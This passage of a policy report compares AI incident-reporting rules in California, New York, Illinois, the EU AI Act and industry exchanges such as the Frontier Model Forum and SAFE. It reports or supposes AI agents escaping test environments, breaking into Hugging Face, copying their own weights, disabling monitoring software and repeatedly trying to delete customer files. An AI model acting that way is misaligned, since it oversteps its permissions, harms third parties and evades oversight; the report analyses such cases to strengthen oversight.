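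LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. The list included only companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and Google and Anthropic were not on it. The law may soon cover many more companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

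Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a company that trained a very capable model with less of it could stay outside the law. A covered company needs to report only incidents involving models above the threshold, although the act encourages it to report others. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers.

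A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The most urgent warnings may therefore not go to Cal OES first.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The act does not require the developer to explain the cause, describe what it has fixed or list similar events, all of which the NRC requires from a reactor operator. A developer that learns more can choose to amend its report, whereas a reactor operator must keep calling the NRC while an event continues. Cal OES could use such a report to decide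 whether to ask more questions, but an engineer at another company would learn little from it.

### What happens to the reports

Cal OES takes reports through an online portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre. Its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal, which members of the public can use as well as companies. If an AI agent attacked a company's systems, that company could report the attack even if the agent's developer didn't. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's.

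Large frontier developers must also use the portal to send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They send these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Internal use matters because a company may rely on a powerful model for months before anyone outside the company has access to it. Developers send the summaries whether or not an incident has occurred, so the state could learn of a growing problem that no event has yet revealed. However, the company decides how to assess the risk and what to put in the summary. Cal OES must restrict access to staff who specifically need the information.

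Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and campaigners can't obtain them by request. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Unlike INPO's argument about frankness, this reason is strongest for reports of unfixed weaknesses.

Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The act has no procedure for warning other AI developers, so if one company reports that a model defeated a common type of monitor, its competitors may still be relying on that type of monitor a year later.

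From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. How useful this is will depend on how many incident reports Cal OES receives. If it has received only two, it may not be able to disclose much more than that number without revealing who sent them.

### What a company risks by staying silent

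A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. This is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. If, hypothetically, a company saw a one-in-five chance that the state would discover an unreported incident, the expected penalty would be at most $200,000 (0.2 × $1 million). Bad publicity would probably worry the company more, but that risk also depends on somebody discovering the incident.

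SB 53 also penalises large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks, and an honest incident report might contain evidence of a breach. The act has no safe harbour to prevent the Attorney General from using that evidence. It keeps companies' reports secret from the public but doesn't give companies the immunity that Denmark gave its pilots.

The state would probably be most likely to hear about a hidden incident from an employee. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff for whistleblowing if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove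 by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

This protection does not cover contractors, and an engineer outside safety work would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law. The act protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, but it does not list Cal OES, the agency that receives incident reports.

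### How legislators narrowed the bill

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, keep the ability to shut them down and undergo annual outside audits. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, which published its recommendations in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to carry out those recommendations.

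A mid-2025 draft of SB 53 had a broader trigger for reporting. According to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have required developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights. The final act added the condition that somebody die or be injured. The draft would also have made companies publish their assessments of risk from internal use, which no major developer was then doing. Under the final act, they send confidential summaries instead.

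The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes legislators made to answer opponents. They limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the independent audits due to begin in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered.

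One change, by contrast, widened the definition of catastrophic risk. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the final act lowered the number of people to 50.

Anthropic supported the bill, along with a large coalition of safety, labour and civil society groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The bill probably could not have become law without some narrowing, given what had happened to SB 1047. But limiting reports to actual harm did more damage than most of the other concessions, because it excluded near misses that the state is unlikely to hear about in any other way. Wiener told Mission Local in September 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, that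 Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since copied much of SB 53 almost word for word, including all four kinds of incident. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table uses the rewritten New York text (the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Illinois's governor signed on 6 July 2026.

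| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Four kinds of incident; models above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining, or having facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from having facts for a reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule |
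| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised annual summaries from January 2027 | Same exemption; summaries from January 2028 | Same exemption; summaries by January 2029 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Apparently 1 January 2027 |

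The start date for incident reporting is less certain in Illinois than in the other states. *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and many of its duties begin in 2028. The act sets the 2028 date for safety frameworks and audits but gives no separate date for incident reports, so they appear to be due from 2027. However, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, seems to treat 2028 as the start date for incident reports too.

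The shorter deadlines will probably matter more than California's, even for Californian companies. All three laws apply to developers based in other states, so a model that people use across the country falls under all of them. If a developer discovers a critical safety incident on 1 March 2027, it must tell New York by 4 March but has until 16 March to tell California. The "reasonable belief" standard also makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by arguing that its internal investigation has not finished.

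New York and Illinois allow higher penalties for repeat violations, up to $3 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also notes that New York's regulators can make rules implementing the law, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. New York could therefore clarify a vague phrase such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" without a new statute.

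Illinois has gone furthest in checking companies' claims. From 2028, each large developer must pay for an annual audit by a third party with no financial interest in it. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises without taking copies, much as NRC staff read INPO's evaluations. The audit covers the developer's safety framework, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The audit need not cover the separate section on reporting, so an auditor could find that the developer's system for spotting incidents is poor without checking whether it reported every incident.

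None of this widens the set of reportable events. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice. If they do, that standard will include California's narrow definition, under which a developer need not report stolen weights until somebody is hurt.

### The federal government

As of early December 2026, no federal law specifically requires frontier AI developers to report safety incidents, and none overrides the state laws that do. Federal policy on frontier models relies on voluntary cooperation. According to Crowell & Moring, an executive order set up a voluntary regime and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much computing power brings a model within it.

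The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Executive Order 14365 raises the possibility of legal challenges to state AI laws, and a Justice Department task force is targeting California's, among others. But an executive order can't strike down a state law by itself. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says a challenge would need further action by an agency or a court, and advises companies to assume that the California and New York requirements remain fully in effect.

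Congress is considering several proposals. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described a House bill that could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. A Senate draft in September would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

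SB 53 allows developers to follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if Cal OES formally accepts it. Cal OES may accept a federal law, regulation or even guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then violates California law if it breaks that standard. This provision would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice and could make voluntary federal guidance binding on those that choose it. But the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so Cal OES might no longer learn of incidents that developers must now report to it. New York's law has a similar clause, and Illinois's also requires the federal standard to mandate independent audits.

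The clause does not protect SB 53 from preemption. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and a federal law could end the state reports without requiring federal ones. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. For example, a developer might never report an incident during military work to California if its contract forbade disclosure.

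### What is known about compliance

Almost nobody outside the state government and the companies can tell how well SB 53 is working, because the reports are secret and the first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. In August 2026 a legislative committee chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because companies might have had nothing to report, judged that their incidents fell below the threshold, or broken the law.

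*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, is the fullest study of how California should run the system. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which detailed rules would work. The state relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, and public bodies then check what the companies say. Ziosi and colleagues expect early choices, including how officials triage incident information, to shape California's approach for years. They also conclude that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Cal OES, and another has joined Anthropic.

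The case for starting with disclosure is reasonable. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, although the think tank is generally wary of regulation. But the incident rules will supply little evidence if most instructive failures fall outside them. California has also so far relied more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that one recent state law creates a voluntary tier of approved auditors and another will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited.

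Newsom has moved towards a tougher approach. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later the state published its recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The press release announcing them, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

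Independent testers with regular access to developers' systems could give California some of the benefits the NRC gets from its resident inspectors, including a chance to notice incidents that companies had not reported. These are only recommendations for now, and OpenAI has proposed its own amendments. California bills ordinarily take effect in the January after they pass, so a wider reporting duty enacted in 2027 would normally begin in 2028. Legislators could make it take effect sooner with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.

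## The EU AI Act's two serious-incident duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many incidents that fall below California's threshold. Serious harm to one person can be enough, as can serious property damage that hurts nobody. The Act contains two reporting duties, which people often confuse. Article 73 applies to companies that supply AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, and Article 55 applies to those that make the most capable general-purpose models. The two articles share a definition of "serious incident" but differ in who receives the reports, when they are due and when the duty starts to apply.

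### Article 73: AI systems for sensitive uses

Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk AI systems". A provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Most high-risk systems are intended for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit or ranking emergency calls. Others are safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts.

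The provider reports to the national body that polices products (the market surveillance authority) in the country where the incident occurred. Some reports go instead to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. These mainly concern systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online text of the article as it stood in July 2026, gives the deadlines. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people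 in several countries. A provider that doesn't yet know enough can send an incomplete report first.

Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack near the bottom of the queue, and the caller dies. The ambulance service would normally tell the provider, which would have to report the death within 10 days. If the service can't reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, it must report the death itself, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The provider then has to investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must also tell the Commission about every serious incident, whether or not they act on it.

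The Article 73 duty is narrower where another EU law already requires equivalent reports. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the example of critical infrastructure, which has its own cybersecurity reporting rules. Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights in that case. A similar limit applies to medical devices.

Very little of this applies yet. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date still shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. That summer, the Act's first major amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73's date does not seem to have changed, but the postponed rules include those that decide which systems count as high-risk, so the provider of the emergency-call system probably has no duty to report until December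 2027.

### Article 55: the most capable models

The duty on frontier AI companies is already in force. It applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models that are about as capable as the most advanced ones or more capable. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the full clause. Providers must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Article 55 sets no deadline in days.

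One event can trigger both duties. If the emergency-call system ran on another company's general-purpose model, the system's provider would report the death to a national authority and the model's provider would report it to the AI Office. Both reports would go to government. Neither duty creates an exchange among companies, such as the one INPO runs alongside government reporting in the nuclear industry.

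### What makes an incident "serious"

Under Article 3(49), an AI system's malfunction or other incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- somebody's death, or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

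The word "indirectly" widens the definition considerably, because AI systems often do harm through people who trust them. The death would still count even if a dispatcher had made the final decision about the ambulance.

Other words are harder to apply. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports that companies have criticised the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. For example, it is unclear whether a malfunction that cuts off a city's power for two days causes "irreversible" disruption if engineers then restore the power. In September 2025, the European Commission tried to clarify such points in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which describes incident reports as an early warning system and a way to hold providers responsible. But the guidance is for high-risk systems, so a frontier developer can use it only by analogy.

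The words "leads to" narrow the definition most, because they require some harm to follow. Article 3(49) doesn't mention near misses. If an AI agent tries to delete a hospital's patient records and a permission block stops it, none of the listed harms has occurred. By contrast, a nuclear reactor operator who found a valve wrongly closed would have to report it, even if the pumps that relied on it had not been needed.

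A 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents also fits the definition poorly. The agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, but stole nothing and did no measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the European rules have no clear category for such behaviour. OpenAI eventually filed an EU report about the wiki, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nobody has explained which obligation it was meant to satisfy.

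### The Code of Practice: deadlines for frontier developers

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote for the European Commission, supplies most of the detail missing from Article 55. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to sending an initial report by a deadline that depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report under the Code | Deadline under Article 73 |
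|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | No separate category |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

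The Code's deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after it hears of the incident. A company might read in the news that hackers have attacked a bank and learn only a month later that they used its model. It must report even without proof if it suspects that its model was reasonably likely to have been involved. Signatories also commit to looking for incidents in outside sources such as media reports and research papers, and to telling users and other companies how to report incidents to them.

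The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the company's response and anything the company recommends the authorities do. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, including a root-cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs that helped produce them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

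Suppose a company learns on 1 March that a model has copied its own weights to an outside server. The initial report is due by 6 March and an update by 3 April. If the company resolves the incident on 20 April, it has until 19 June to send the final report.

This is much closer to the NRC's requirements than to the "short and plain statement" that satisfies California, but the Code's definition of "resolved" is a weakness. An incident is resolved when the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company is the first to judge whether it has done this, and it could delay the final report for months by treating an incident as unresolved. It would still have to send monthly updates, but they need to add a root-cause analysis only "as available". The NRC's 60-day deadline leaves less room for delay because it runs from the day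 the plant discovers the event.

### Stolen weights and near misses

The five-day category is the Code's most useful addition because it covers cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention. A signatory whose model weights are stolen should report the theft within five days, whereas California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

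A reluctant company could still argue that no "serious incident" has occurred if a thief has copied the weights but not yet used them. Article 3(49) requires one of the listed harms, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. The argument isn't very convincing from a signatory, which has accepted a deadline that specifically mentions stolen weights, and the theft might count as serious harm to property anyway. A company that hasn't signed the Code could make the same argument more easily.

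The Code requires less for near misses than for serious incidents. It sets no deadline for reporting a near miss, which it defines as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories must consider near misses when they identify a model's risks. If a near miss involving their own model or a similar one suggests that the risk is unacceptable, they must reassess their safety framework, the document that sets out how they manage catastrophic and other large-scale risks. They must give the AI Office access to any resulting update within five business days. A serious-incident report can also include near misses if the company's monitoring finds a pattern that seems connected to the incident.

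Suppose a developer finds in its logs that its agents have tried 40 times to delete customers' files and that a permission block stopped every attempt. The developer should study the attempts, and perhaps change its framework, but it has nothing to report as a serious incident. If the block fails on the forty-first attempt and a customer suffers serious damage, the developer must report within 15 days. The earlier attempts belong in a later update or the final report, although they would have been more useful to the AI Office before the block failed.

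### Signatories and everyone else

Signing the Code is optional, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign must show its compliance another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI has signed the whole Code, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

For a developer that has not signed the Code, the only legal deadline is "without undue delay". If it reported a cyberattack after eight days, the AI Office would have to argue that eight days was too long in the circumstances, because the Code's five-day commitment would not bind the developer. The Code would probably still influence the answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to behave.

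Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence. In November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Companies can use it to supply the information the Code requires.

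### Secrecy and penalties

The AI Office handles both kinds of signatory report under the confidentiality rules in Article 78, which protect interests such as trade secrets and security. Neither kind is meant for the public, and the Code doesn't provide for anonymised annual summaries like California's.

The Code provides a partial way to warn other developers. When signatories identify a model's risks, they must consider relevant information that the AI Office has sent them or published. The AI Office could therefore remove the names from a report about a failed safeguard, send signatories the lesson and expect them to take it into account. SB 53 has no equivalent, but the Code doesn't require the AI Office to share such lessons.

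The Code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with European data-protection law, under which notifying the authorities of a data breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. The statement may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but it isn't a safe harbour, because nothing in the Code stops the AI Office from investigating a company over what a root-cause analysis reveals.

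The possible penalties are much larger than California's $1 million per violation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

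A large fine is a weak deterrent if the regulator never hears about the incident. The AI Office has no resident inspectors, but it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An engineer who knows about an unreported escape can therefore go directly to the agency that should have received the report. SB 53 does not clearly protect an engineer who does the same.

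### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking an internal cybersecurity test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, identify the two models behind the agents as GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI later found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 covers such a case.

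The main obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a matching exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before release. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy think tank cep, points out that the model in that incident was unreleased and the evaluation was internal.

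*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but partly by luck. Whether the Act covers an incident in testing can depend on chance features of the model involved, so the next such incident may not be covered.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts only what happens before a model goes on the market, so whether a company must report an escape during testing can depend on the model's release date. Suppose a company runs the same test on a model it already sells in Europe and on one it plans to release next month, and both escape and do the same damage to the same victim. The company must report the first escape but probably not the second. The release date may have little to do with safety testing or European law. Lawfare notes that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 Sol's release at the request of the US government.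 Such a delay could determine whether the AI Office is entitled to a report.

One of several arguments for wider coverage rests on *Recital 115* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". That seems to include testing. But a recital can help a court interpret an article and can't override one, and "development" could mean only further work on a model already on sale.

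A better argument is that an unreleased model may legally be a version of a released one. The Code treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as the same model, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models take a similar approach to models that a company develops from one large initial training run. This would bring some internal research models within Article 55, but it would add another arbitrary distinction, because coverage would depend on whether the researchers had started from a released model or trained a new one from scratch.

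*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. Another recital gives this view some support, because it exempts purely internal use of a model only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products might well fail the first condition. That is harder to argue for a model that researchers have only tested.

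The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly sealed test. The agents did reach the real world, but an escape doesn't fit well with the Act's definition of real-world testing, which is something a company does deliberately to gather data on a system in its intended use.

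The Commission has not published an answer. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU maintains its rules already give regulators the tools they need. The AI Office also asks providers whether their models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This suggests that the office considers containment part of its job. In early December a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests.

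Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the incidents could legally count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and signatories to the Code have accepted that this work includes development before release. The Commission could therefore argue that a company broke the Act by testing a dangerous model carelessly, without having to prove that it owed anyone an incident report. But a fine on those grounds would not settle the reporting question, so the next company whose unreleased model escaped could still argue that it had no duty to tell the AI Office.

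## Channels run by the AI companies

A developer that does not have to report an escaped model to the AI Office can still warn its competitors. By autumn 2026 the AI industry had one working exchange for such warnings, run by the Frontier Model Forum. Two more schemes, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), existed only on paper. OpenAI had also begun to publish accounts of its models' misbehaviour under a policy it wrote itself. None of these comes close to INPO yet, and the main thing they lack is a way to make reluctant companies take part.

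### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Forum has six members, whom its executive director, Meserole (2026), named in testimony to Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with their experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary, and according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only member firms can take part. That leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

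- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that someone could exploit, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) or a way of poisoning training data.
- *Threats* are attempts to break into frontier models or manipulate them, including who is behind the attempts and how they work.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

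If one member finds a style of prompt that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it can send the prompt to the other five, whose models may well have the same weakness. A Frontier Model Forum brief from May 2026 lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive. For example, they may test their own models with the prompt or generate training data to fix the weakness, but they may not use it to improve their products in other ways. INPO has a similar rule against using members' information for commercial advantage.

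The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It credits the sharing with concrete safety improvements at member firms but gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks the members have shared or whether one company supplied most of them.

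The agreement isn't public either. A commenter in an October 2025 online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, noted that this makes it impossible to know how, or even whether, the Forum enforces it. The Forum's published descriptions mention no deadlines, inspections or penalties, and a member that shares nothing probably breaks no rule. The same commenter also saw an advantage in the arrangement, because a company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers share worrying results with other labs even when they would never approve publication.

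A less obvious weakness is that the three categories describe knowledge rather than events. For an INPO member, a pump failure is reason enough to record it. If a coding agent switches off a monitoring program, an AI company could share this as a weakness or as evidence of autonomy, but no category covers why engineers gave the agent that permission or how long it took anyone to notice. The operators at Three Mile Island needed the equivalent details from Davis-Besse.

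The Forum wants voluntary channels to handle most near misses. It argues that if the law required reports of every anomaly, the volume would hide the serious ones and companies would share less freely. The argument has some merit, since the NRC would learn little from thousands of reports about clogged filters. But it depends on a voluntary channel that systematically collects near misses, and the Forum has not described one.

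The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, and it warns about triggering legal duties by accident, which is a real risk. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. If one member tells another that hackers have used the second company's model to break into a bank, that warning could start the five-day period. The second company's lawyers might then prefer not to receive warnings.

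But the attack on the bank still happened, and the AI Office should hear about it. For decades, telling INPO about an event has not excused nuclear operators from telling the NRC. A law could sensibly promise that joining an exchange creates no new duties, but it should not let a company ignore an incident because the company learned of it in confidence.

### SAFE: a duty to report, for those who join

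The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and their customers, formed in late July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 4 August it published a draft of SAFE for comment. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, hosts the project. According to the Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat worked on the draft.

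SAFE would require its members to report particular events to a shared body, which the Forum does not appear to do. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft's terms. A member would have to report when an AI system:

- gets into or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

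Members would also report certain near misses. An event would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, so SAFE would cover many break-ins that fall below California's threshold. A company would still have to report an event if its agent treated the situation as a simulation, because under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

Suppose a member learns on Monday 1 March 2027 that its agent has broken into a supplier's server, and suppose all the deadlines run from that day. The member would tell the supplier as soon as possible and any affected customers within 72 hours, a limit that Cybersecurity Dive reports. A confidential report to SAFE would be due by Friday 5 March, four business days later. The member would publish a preliminary account "when appropriate" by 31 March and provide an update on the repairs by 30 May.

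The member would also have to preserve the evidence, including the prompts, the agent's actions and the permissions it held. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls. It might also publish tests and detection rules that anyone could use. An AI agent can leave a detailed trail, so SAFE's records could be more useful than INPO's, which often don't include a cause.

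Near misses might be the most valuable part of what these channels share. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), points out that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. He also explains that the usual system for reporting software flaws doesn't fit, because when an agent finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be no faulty line of code to patch.

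SAFE only loosely resembles NASA's aviation reporting system, to which its backers compare it. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, likened the software that surrounds an AI agent and records its actions to a flight recorder, but flight recorders are used in accident investigation, which is the NTSB's job rather than NASA's. Unlike NASA's system, SAFE would collect reports from companies rather than individuals, and it would give them no safe harbour. A victim's lawyers might try to obtain the evidence that members would preserve under the draft.

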